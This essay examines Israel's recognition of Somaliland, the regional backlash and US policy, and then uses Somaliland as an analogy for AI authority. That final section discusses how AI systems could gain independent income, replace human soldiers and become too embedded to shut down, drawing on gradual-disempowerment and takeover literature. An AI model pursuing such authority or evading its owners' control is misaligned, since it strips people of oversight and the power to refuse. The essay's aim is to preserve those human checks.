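Somalia's foreign ministry called the recognition a "deliberate attack" on its sovereignty. Somalia's defence minister, Ahmed Fiqi, asked Saudi Arabia to take military action against Somaliland. Egypt's foreign minister called his counterparts in Somalia, Turkey and Djibouti, and the four jointly condemned Israel. Turkey's foreign ministry linked the decision to what it called Israel's expansionism and its efforts to prevent recognition of a Palestinian state.

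The East African Community joined the African Union in condemning Israel. The European Union's response was milder. EEAS's *Israel/Somalia* (2025), a statement from its diplomatic service, reaffirmed Somalia's territorial integrity and encouraged Somaliland and Somalia to talk. Ethiopia and Kenya also cautiously reaffirmed Somalia's sovereignty.

Somalia's ambassador addressed an emergency meeting of the UN Security Council. The Council cannot cancel a recognition, but it can urge other governments not to follow, as it did in 1983 after Turkey recognised Northern Cyprus. It would struggle to pass a similar resolution on Somaliland, because the United States has a veto and defended Israel's right to recognise the territory.

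Djibouti took the most concrete step, suspending all diplomatic and commercial ties with Somaliland. This could hurt Somaliland traders who do business through Djibouti.

Saudi Arabia could do much more harm by banning Somaliland's livestock again. RUSI places it in a bloc with Egypt and Turkey that supports Mogadishu. Somaliland reported record livestock exports for the year to April 2026, which suggests that Saudi Arabia had not imposed a new ban by then, but only about four of those months came after Israel's recognition.

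The Emirates officially support Somalia's sovereignty but have kept their ties with Somaliland. RUSI says they are widely reported to have helped arrange Israel's decision. It says another reason for Somalia's break with the Emirates in January 2026 was that a Yemeni separatist leader they backed had entered Somalia's territory through Somaliland.

Armed groups also responded with threats. The Houthis said they would treat any Israeli presence in Somaliland as a military target. After Sa'ar's visit, al-Shabaab called Somaliland's leaders apostates, urged its supporters to attack, and recalled the Hargeisa bombings of 2008. RUSI considers al-Shabaab's permanent presence in Somaliland limited, but those bombings showed that the group can carry out attacks there without a large one.

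### Opinion in Somaliland and the resettlement reports

Some Somalilanders celebrated the recognition. Others objected because of the war in Gaza, as support for the Palestinians is strong across the Somali territories. The authorities arrested several clerics and scholars who spoke against the agreement, and reportedly also people who displayed Palestinian flags. RUSI found the divisions sharpest in the east and west, where many people already distrusted Hargeisa. It also found that even some supporters of independence think recognition on these terms is worse than none.

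Nobody has published a reliable survey, so the size of each camp is unknown. The arrests make it harder to estimate, because people who fear jail are less likely to protest. The arrests also weaken Somaliland's claim to be a democracy that deserves recognition on its merits.

Much of the suspicion concerns Gaza's population. From 2024, several reports said that Israel was considering forcibly moving Palestinians from Gaza to the region. Somaliland's government said that the recognition had nothing to do with the Palestinian issue, but Somalia's government and the Palestinian Authority believe the two are connected. The reports do not describe an agreement by Somaliland to accept anyone. Accepting Palestinians would also be very dangerous for Irro at home, whatever Israel offered in return.

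According to i24NEWS, Somaliland is ready to send 2,000 soldiers to the Gaza Strip as part of an international stabilisation force. This would show Israel and the United States that Somaliland can be useful, but it would put its soldiers among Palestinians to carry out a plan that many people in Somaliland distrust. It would also take troops from an army that lost a war in 2023.

### What one recognition changes

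Recognition by Israel has full legal effect between Israel and Somaliland. The two can sign treaties, exchange ambassadors with diplomatic immunity and accept each other's passports. Israeli courts can treat Somaliland's government as the government of a foreign state. *Somaliland*, an America First Policy Institute paper, says that lack of status limits the territory's ability to make formal trade agreements. Somaliland can now make such agreements with Israel.

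Israel's recognition doesn't require any other government to change anything. On the declaratory view of recognition, Somaliland's status is the same as before, and on the constitutive view it has become a state only in its dealings with Israel. Under either view, Israel's decision strengthens one part of Somaliland's case, because exchanging ambassadors is good evidence of a capacity to enter into relations with other states.

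Somaliland still has most of the problems caused by non-recognition. To join the UN, it would need a recommendation from the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members could veto it, and then two-thirds of the votes in the General Assembly. International lenders, and banks and insurers outside Israel, can continue to treat Somaliland as part of Somalia.

One country's recognition can fail to bring others. Turkey is still the only UN member that recognises Northern Cyprus, more than forty years after it declared independence. Somaliland starts from a better position because it was once a separate colonial territory and no foreign army created it. But much of the value of Israel's recognition still depends on whether another state follows.

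RUSI argues that recognition has deepened Somaliland's isolation. That fits the first weeks, when Djibouti cut its ties and nearly every government in the region sided with Somalia. The argument fits the rest of 2026 less well, because Irro visited Jerusalem and Washington, Ethiopia kept up military and diplomatic contacts, and DP World continued to run the port. Somaliland's relations with Arab and Muslim governments have suffered most, and its trade depends heavily on them.

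### Whether Israel is becoming a patron

Israel does not fund Somaliland's budget. Israeli help with farming or water would be useful, but it would be ordinary aid unless Israel also began paying Somaliland's soldiers and officials.

Israel has not publicly promised to defend Somaliland. An Israeli base would make their relationship more like Turkey's with Northern Cyprus only if Israel used its forces to protect Somaliland as well as to watch Yemen. A base without that promise could leave Somaliland less safe, because the Houthis and al-Shabaab have said they would attack it.

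Israel has helped most with diplomacy, by giving Somaliland its first ambassador and a government willing to speak for it. But Israel's advocacy has limited value in Africa and the Arab world, where many governments are hostile to it, and it has no UN veto. Israel is therefore an important ally but not yet a patron. The United States has the money, forces and veto that Israel cannot offer, which helps explain why Irro spent much of 2026 trying to win it over.

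### Taiwan and China

Somaliland's relationship with Taiwan helps it in Washington. In July 2020 Taiwan's foreign ministry announced that the two would open representative offices in each other's capitals and cooperate in fisheries, agriculture, energy, health, education and information technology, according to allAfrica. This was not diplomatic recognition, though some reports have called it that. Taiwan keeps similar offices in dozens of countries that do not recognise it, because an office can handle visas, trade and aid without settling either side's legal status. Even if Taiwan had recognised Somaliland, Israel would still be the first UN member to do so, since Taiwan is not a member.

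China claims Taiwan and objects to any official contact with it. On 16 September 2026, during Irro's visit to the United States, China warned him of serious consequences if he crossed its line on Taiwan, and publicly called Somaliland part of Somalia. On 21 October, China and Djibouti issued a joint communiqué after talks in Beijing. Saxafi Media (2026), in *Trump’s Somaliland Remarks Meet China–Djibouti Pushback*, reports that the two governments opposed recognition of Somaliland in the communiqué, called it "an inseparable part" of Somalia and condemned its dealings with Taiwan.

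China takes this position partly because it argues that Taiwan cannot leave China, which makes it awkward to accept that Somaliland could leave Somalia. China also has a military base in Djibouti. A commission that advises the US Congress on China concluded in November 2025 that Beijing supported Somalia to prevent "the emergence of a democratic foothold" near that base, according to allAfrica. This is an American interpretation of Chinese motives, and the Taiwan dispute alone would probably explain China's policy.

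Somaliland's friendship with Taiwan wins it support in the US Congress, but it also gives China, which can veto Somaliland's admission to the UN, a stronger reason to do so.

In September 2025 the leaders of two congressional bodies concerned with China asked the State Department to give Somaliland a travel advisory separate from Somalia's (Select Committee on the CCP and CECC, 2025). They cited Somaliland's support for Taiwan and its resistance to Chinese influence, and noted that a 2023 American defence law already treats Somaliland as distinct from Somalia's federal member states. The law lets officials plan separate cooperation with Somaliland but does not recognise it as a state.

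### American policy before Irro's visit

The State Department restated its support for Somalia's territorial integrity within days of Israel's announcement. It also told the BBC that it had a "good working relationship" with Somaliland, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. walks diplomatic tightrope on Somalia unity after Israel’s Somaliland move*.

The department set out its position more fully in a report to Congress in June 2026. Duale's *U.S. State Department Highlights Somaliland’s Strategic Value* explains that Congress had required the report, titled "Potential Areas for Improved United States Engagement with Somaliland", in a spending law. Somali Guardian's *US hands diplomatic win to Somalia by affirming sovereignty over Somaliland* quotes the key passage, in which the United States recognises the sovereignty and territorial integrity of Somalia, "which includes the region of Somaliland".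 The next sentence places cooperation with Somaliland "within that framework".

The report was still friendly. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, it said that Berbera's port and airport could create opportunities for American investment and exports. One supporter of independence told Somaliland Chronicle that it was "a positive and important opening" but not recognition. Middle East Forum's *The State Department Just Handed Turkey the Horn of Africa* was highly critical, arguing that Washington had given up its best chance of a new military site on the Gulf of Aden. That goes too far, because the report's wording rules out recognition for now but does not stop the United States from using Berbera.

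Around the start of August, the head of US Africa Command, General Dagvin Anderson, said in Mogadishu that the United States had no plans to recognise Somaliland. Garowe Online reported that he also dismissed suggestions of a US base in Somaliland, although the command's officers had visited in recent years.

### Irro in the United States

Irro was in the United States from 5 to 19 September 2026. In a speech on 14 September at the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation in Washington, he presented Berbera as a modern deep-water port that Africa Command had already assessed. He said Somaliland had kept militants and pirates off its coast for three decades without recognition. In an interview two days later, he offered American investors the port and Somaliland's minerals, and said military access was negotiable. Later that month he suggested naming Berbera's airport after President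 Trump.

Irro acknowledged that he went home without a promise of recognition. Jim Loucks, in allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026), compares Irro's visit with an agreement that the United States signed that same month with Denmark and Greenland. The agreement gave American forces permanent access to Greenland and the option of more bases, and left sovereignty with Denmark. All the governments with a claim to Greenland signed it. An American base at Berbera would need the consent of Somaliland, which controls the port, but Washington regards the territory as part of Somalia.

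The visit also exposed weaknesses in Irro's case. Somalilanders shared clips of him hesitating over questions about minerals and regional security. Joshua Meservey, who moderated the Hudson event, said that Irro had made the right argument but that Somaliland had not consistently explained why recognition was necessary. The criticism was fair, because a port and a base are reasons to work with Somaliland, and foreign companies and governments have already done that without recognising it.

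### "A totally different country"

On 12 October Trump told a rally in Youngstown, Ohio, that Somaliland was "a totally different country" from Somalia. Somaliland's officials welcomed the remark, but it had no legal effect.

Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, asked Trump in August 2025 to recognise Somaliland. He raised the issue again at a Senate hearing on 10 November, when he questioned Devin Kennington, Trump's nominee for ambassador to Somalia. Kennington said that existing US policy recognised Somalia's sovereignty over Somaliland. Cruz twice asked whether he agreed with the president, and allAfrica reports that Kennington would say only that conditions in Somaliland were "very different" from those elsewhere in Somalia. Kennington promised to visit Somaliland and strengthen the relationship, but he could not say what was preventing recognition.

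According to allAfrica, Cruz told Kennington that his confirmation depended on the State Department following the president's guidance, and repeated the threat a few days later. One senator can delay a confirmation, but a majority can still approve the nominee.

Under the US constitution the president alone decides which foreign states to recognise, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, so Trump could order the State Department to recognise Somaliland if he wanted to. That makes it hard to believe the department is holding him back, as Cruz's complaint assumes. Until Trump gives that order, the June report and Kennington's testimony are better guides to American policy than a sentence at a rally. On 25 November Garowe Online reported that Washington had again affirmed Somalia's sovereignty, including over Somaliland.

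No second UN member had recognised Somaliland by early December. Saxafi Media's *Somaliland* described a discussion on 4 December at which Bashir Goth, Somaliland's representative in Washington, and Peter Pham, a former US envoy, still argued that the territory was too important to overlook.

### Cook and Hoehne on American recognition

Steven Cook, of the Council on Foreign Relations, made the strategic case for recognition in *Foreign Policy* in September 2026. According to allAfrica, he wrote that Somaliland's officials wanted Washington as a partner and had "something to offer", above all Berbera's port and the airfield beside it. He saw the main aims as confronting the Houthis and Iran's Revolutionary Guards and keeping shipping lanes open. He contrasted Somaliland with Somalia, which he called a source of terrorism, piracy and extremism. He accepted that some eastern clans preferred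 Mogadishu, which could lead to violence, but Irro's commitment to peaceful dialogue reassured him.

Hoehne replied ten days later that this was naive. He pointed to the long opposition in the east, the defeat of Somaliland's army in 2023 and the new North East State. He thought American recognition could therefore start a war, not just a clan dispute that Irro could settle by talking.

Hoehne also rejected Cook's picture of Somalia, arguing that the United States had helped create the disorder Cook complained about, first by intervening in 1992 and then by backing Ethiopia's invasion in December 2006. Al-Shabaab grew from a few hundred active fighters before that invasion to several thousand by mid-2007, and some of the recruits were young men from Hargeisa who went to defend Mogadishu. Hoehne contrasted this with Rwanda, where outsiders failed to stop the 1994 genocide and a rebel army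 ended it and built a stable, authoritarian state. He concluded that recognising Somaliland against the wishes of Somalia and the eastern clans would be another harmful intervention.

Hoehne is right about the east. Recognizing Somaliland within the borders of the old protectorate would mean treating the people of Las Anod as part of a state whose army had shelled them. It might also encourage the government in Hargeisa to try to retake the town.

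His historical argument is weaker. The interventions of 1992 and 2006 put foreign soldiers into Somalia, whereas recognition is a diplomatic act and could have quite different effects. Rwanda is only one case, and a rebel victory explains its stability at least as well as the absence of foreign troops does. Israel's recognition is a closer precedent, and it had not started a new war over Las Anod by December 2026. That is only mildly reassuring, because American recognition would matter far more to both sides.

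Washington could reduce the danger by recognising Somaliland without endorsing its eastern border. Governments often recognise states whose borders are unsettled, as the United States did with Israel in 1948. Hargeisa would dislike the omission, since its legal case depends on the colonial border, but might accept it in exchange for American recognition. Cook would still have to explain what recognition would give the United States that it could not get by renting a berth and a runway.

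## What authority of this kind would require of an AI system

No AI system has authority like that of Somaliland's government. A ministry that uses an AI system to draft letters or sort applications is still exercising its own authority, and it can stop using the system. Somaliland is useful for thinking about what would keep the arrangement going if many people obeyed an AI system that no recognised state had put in charge. But it is only one case, and its rulers were humans who lived among the people they governed. It can suggest conditions to look for, but it cannot prove that an AI system would need all of them or that they would be enough.

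*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes treating some AI systems as actors in society because other institutions already do, and notes that companies have legal standing without having minds. These AI systems direct people's attention, help determine who gets access to opportunities, and give answers that people rely on even when the answers are wrong. This gives them influence but not authority. People under an authority accept decisions they dislike, as the Esa Musa did in 1992 when they gave up compensation they had demanded.

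| Condition | In Somaliland | Counterpart for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance that people can withdraw | Clans that could join or leave the settlement | People who could go back to human decision-makers |
| Income that depends on the governed | Port duties and merchants' loans | Payments from the people under its authority |
| Brokers whom rivals trust | Elders from clans outside a quarrel | A system, or people vouching for it, that both sides trust |
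| A rough balance of force | No clan could dominate the others | No group able to impose the system on the rest |
| A claimant unable or unwilling to act | Somalia | The system's owner and the state where its computers are |
| Trade that needs no recognition | Livestock, remittances and the port contract | Dealings that do not require it to be a legal person |

### Acceptance that people can withdraw

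The Habar Yunis stopped cooperating with Egal's government in 1993, fought it, and later rejoined in return for a larger share of it. Because clans could leave, the government had to offer them something to stay. An AI system with this kind of authority would also have to let people leave, which could be fairly easy at first. People might bring it their land disputes because it was quick and cheap, and return to elders or courts if they disliked its decisions.

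Keeping the elders and courts available would be harder. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that firms and governments that keep people in charge will fall behind those that hand decisions to AI, and that people will stop learning skills they expect machines to take over. If AI systems write and interpret the law, the law could become too complicated to use without an AI system. A person might then keep the right to reject a decision but find no human official able to make a different one.

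Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who organise and resist. He expects that merely anticipating very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict. The revolt in Las Anod gives him some support. But the town's residents had armed men, elders who could call a meeting, and another government to join. People who relied on an AI system for their courts and records would need working replacements before they could refuse it, so they would have to insist on keeping human courts and officials while those still functioned.

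### Income and the comparison with oil states

Somaliland's revenue bargaining mostly benefited a few rich lenders. But because the government needed local money, some of the people it ruled could bring it down, as Tuur learned when he lost the customs duties from Berbera.

An AI system with its own income from elsewhere would not depend on the people it governed for revenue, much like a state that lives on oil instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use oil states to illustrate how governments become less responsive when they depend less on their citizens. In their account, states have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and rulers would have less reason to educate people or give them a say.

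Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. They expect AI that replaces human labour to remove the first reason. They also think its effects could be worse than those of oil, because an oil industry still employs some people, and the prospect of the oil running out gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

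Both works are mainly about human governments and companies that stop needing people. The argument also applies to an AI system that governs, which might not need even human administrators.

A government can rely on one source of income without being a rentier state. Customs provide about 73 per cent of central government revenue in Somaliland, close to the 75 per cent of government revenue that Drago and Laine attribute to oil in Saudi Arabia. But customs revenue falls if merchants leave or residents can no longer afford imports, whereas foreign buyers pay for Saudi oil whatever happens to most Saudis.

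If a fifth of Somaliland's dutiable trade moved elsewhere, the central government would lose nearly 15 per cent of its revenue, or about $39 million of the $265 million it planned to spend in 2026. If an AI system got 2 per cent of its income from the people it governed and a fifth of that money stopped coming, it would lose 0.4 per cent of its income and could carry on as before.

Sharing the wealth would not restore people's bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues point out that when a state supports its citizens with AI profits, it gains economic leverage over them. An AI system that paid everyone a generous income would have the same leverage, since people might keep quiet for fear of losing their payments. President Egal used money this way on a small scale when he paid eastern elders for their loyalty.

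The evidence from oil states is mixed, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a head between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocrat in power since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 live births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog think that rulers share oil wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because that government could detect unrest early and use drones against it.

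Norway is the usual example of a country that handled oil well. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen, but Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service long before it found oil. Simon Lermen, in a comment on *The Intelligence Curse*, objects that Norway and the Congo differ in too many ways for a comparison to show that institutions made the difference. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that oil harms democracy only in certain periods, such as after the price rises of the 1970s, or in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic.

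Outside income therefore removes one reason for a government to listen to its people, but it does not determine how the government will behave. Engineers might align an AI system, meaning they make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, and those goals could include the welfare of people whose money it did not need. Somaliland's history cannot test this possibility, because clan conferences could not choose a president's motives. If the engineers were wrong about the system, the people it governed could not put pressure on it by withholding payments.

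Lermen also finds it implausible that AI could do every job and still remain safe and under the stable control of a few owners. If he is right, a society with such AI might have more urgent problems than its people losing their bargaining power as taxpayers.

#### Whose income it would be

The comparison with oil states assumes that an AI system could have its own money. Tom Davidson questions this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappeared, people would still own the companies and machines and receive the profits. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it at more than 50 per cent. He expects wealth and power to become concentrated among a few people. He thinks it much less likely that all humans would lose control, unless the AI systems had goals that conflicted with those of their owners.

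Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, also worries about the people who would control the technology. He argues that the owners of capital have always depended on other people's skills and labour, and that AI could end this dependence. Owners would then have little reason to support public education or a guaranteed income for people without work. If Davidson and Carvalho are right, an AI system's apparent authority would belong to its owners, and people should direct their demands at them.

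Legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British officials still collect customs in the king's name, but the king cannot set the rates or spend the money. An owner who understood little of what an AI system did might likewise own it without controlling it. The comparison has limits, because British monarchs lost much of their power through civil war and revolution and must have known they were losing it, whereas the AI system's owner might not.

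Governments could also tax the use of AI. *Position* (2026) urges them to do so before they lose the incentive to serve their citizens. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, a claim that is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. A tax on AI could pay for schools and hospitals, but a government that relied on that tax would still not depend on its citizens' work. Citizens would need some other power over it, such as elections it could not postpone.

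Some governments would struggle to collect the tax at all. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) distinguishes countries whose residents own the AI from countries that import it. In the United States the profits stay at home and the problem is how to share them, while in a country such as Britain they leave as licence fees and the government has to find a way to tax them. A small, poor territory would almost certainly be an importer. Somaliland's officials can hold a shipment of rice at Berbera until its owner pays, but they can't do this with an online service from abroad because there is no cargo.

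People could deny an AI system an independent income in several ways. Customers could decline to buy from it, legislators could bar it from owning property, and a community considering its services could insist on paying for them itself. Paying would cost the community money, but it would also let the community withhold payment.

### Chips, electricity and data centres

An AI system runs on specialised chips in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and stand on land controlled by recognised states. Somaliland's government could survive without recognition because its own police and officials held Berbera, whereas an AI system would depend on buildings policed by those states.

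*AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models competition between countries over AI, presents the hypothesis that a country's AI capabilities will grow quickly and then level off as skilled workers, water, electricity and infrastructure become harder to get. Governments can affect the supply of these resources. In 2026 Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, issued an executive order on "Establishing a Higher Bar for Data Center Development" (cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A government can also refuse planning permission or an electricity connection, or order a company to shut a system down.

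Oil gave governments a stronger position than AI does in one respect. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) notes that foreign oil companies had to make contracts with the governments where the oil was. AI companies instead approach governments as sellers and present AI as something that any country can "grow". A company that has not yet built its data centre can therefore look for a more welcoming country. One state's refusal may only move the project, much as the livestock trade moved between Berbera and Djibouti. Several states would have to agree for the refusal to be effective.

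Shutting a system down could also become very disruptive. Carvalho warns that leading AI companies might be able to produce the effect of a national strike by denying a whole country access to essential software. If hospitals and payment systems relied on one AI system, a government could keep the legal power to switch it off but not dare to use it. A second supplier, or staff who could do the work by hand, would make that power more credible.

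### Legal personality and trade without recognition

Legal personality is the capacity to have legal rights and duties, such as the right to own property, sign contracts and sue. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) explains that nearly all legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person: natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, such as companies. An AI system is not a human being, and building one does not make it a juridical person. Unless a state grants it legal personality, its earnings belong to somebody else.

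An AI system without legal personality would be in a weaker position than Somaliland. Other governments did not recognise Somaliland as a state, but they did recognise its merchants and emigrants as legal persons. Ibrahim Dheere could insure ships, and Dahabshiil could take Barclays to court. Much of Somaliland's trade could do without state recognition because the people and companies conducting it had undisputed legal standing. The AI system would have to act through a person or company, which a court could hold responsible.

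People could still trust an AI system informally, as buyers in Burao trust a livestock broker. But Somaliland's informal trade always had to go through formal institutions at some point, such as a Saudi quarantine station or a British bank, which could refuse it. Banks and regulators could likewise exclude an AI system by requiring a responsible human customer behind every account.

*From Slaves to Synths?* finds little doubt that a state could give an AI system some form of legal personality, and expects that other states would probably recognise it. That expectation is reasonable if the purpose is narrow. For example, law reformers have proposed an "automated driving system entity" to settle who is liable when a driverless car causes harm. The expectation is less safe if the decision has large political effects, as the response to Israel's recognition of Somaliland showed.

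*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) draws a distinction that resembles the dispute over when a territory becomes a state. A company becomes a legal person when a government registers it, while a human being already exists and the government only acknowledges the fact. If lawmakers treated AI systems like companies, they could attach conditions to their legal status. They would find it harder to justify refusing legal status to a system that met an agreed test for being a natural person.

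Neither kind of status would make an AI system a government, since companies and people are both subject to the laws of states. But the right to own property would remove an important obstacle to the independent income that makes the comparison with oil states worrying. Legislators who want to solve a liability problem could create a narrower status without that right.

### Brokers whom rivals trust

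Somaliland's elders could mediate because they came from outside the quarrel and both sides believed they were independent. An AI system belongs to no clan, which might be an advantage. It could also give every party the same hearing at any hour and remember every earlier agreement.

The system's independence would be harder to establish. Each side would want to know who built it, who paid for it, and whether the other side could influence it. The Guurti lost much of its value as a mediator in the 1990s once it became part of the government. An AI mediator owned by a foreign company or the finance ministry would face the same suspicion, and most people could not examine it themselves.

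Elders also had something to lose, because their clans had to answer for what their members did. An AI system has no relatives and cannot feel shame in front of its neighbours. Somebody else would have to guarantee its promises, probably its owner or respected people who agreed to vouch for it. The system could help these guarantors, and might do so well, by drafting terms or keeping records. The guarantors would still hold the authority, because the parties would be trusting them, and either party could refuse the system by rejecting them.

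### Force and the claimants

Somaliland's clans settled with each other partly because none expected to defeat the rest. An AI system has no militia, so people would have to enforce its decisions. Soldiers and police can refuse orders, and Kulveit and colleagues say this helps keep governments connected to human values. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. AI that obeyed the dictator could replace those supporters, and an automated army could make coups more likely.

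Automated forces would therefore destroy the kind of balance that made bargaining worthwhile in Somaliland. They might secure obedience for a long time, but the group that controlled them would have little reason to share power. The practical way to refuse this is to keep enough people in the police and army that no small group or AI system could use force without their cooperation. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales finds that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he calls the case for expecting it speculative. But losing human soldiers' power to refuse would matter long before AI became that powerful.

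An AI system would also face much stronger claimants than Somaliland did. Somalia could declare the Berbera contract void but had no officers at the port to enforce its decision. The company that owns an AI system can usually withdraw it, and the state that hosts the computers can send police into the building, as long as both keep effective control.

But they might be unwilling to act. Ethiopia could have ended Somaliland's self-rule but found it useful to have a quiet border and a friendly government in Hargeisa. Likewise, an owner might leave a profitable system running despite complaints, and a host government might tolerate it for tax revenue or an advantage over a rival country. The owner or government would then be acting as the system's patron. Most AI systems already have something like a patron, because a company pays for their computers. Authority that depended on this support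 would resemble Northern Cyprus's more than Somaliland's.

### Durable authority and legitimate authority

Authority is durable if people go on obeying it through shocks such as a war, a lost market or a leader's death. It is legitimate if the people under it have good reason to accept it, which usually means they agreed to it and can hold it to account. Somaliland held Las Anod for about fifteen years without persuading most residents that it had a right to be there.

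An AI system's authority could last without people's consent, or have their consent and still end quickly. With foreign money and an automated police force, an AI system might rule for decades over people who never agreed to it. Or a town might vote to let one settle its land disputes and be content with the results, but the company could discontinue the product a year later.

Davidson argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI system could be very good, because human rulers are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake. This is a serious argument, and people who lived under Siad Barre might find it persuasive. But good decisions today do not show that people could stop the system if its decisions became worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote while AI systems draft, interpret and carry out the laws. Voters might have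 no power over such a government even if they were satisfied with it.

Obedience is also poor evidence of consent when people have no alternative. Many Somalilanders put up with a small group's control of trade because they feared another war, and people might put up with an AI system because their hospitals would stop working without it. A vote to accept the system would be better evidence of consent if people could repeat it on a fixed date. Neither the system nor its owner should be able to postpone that vote, as the Guurti postpones Somaliland's elections.
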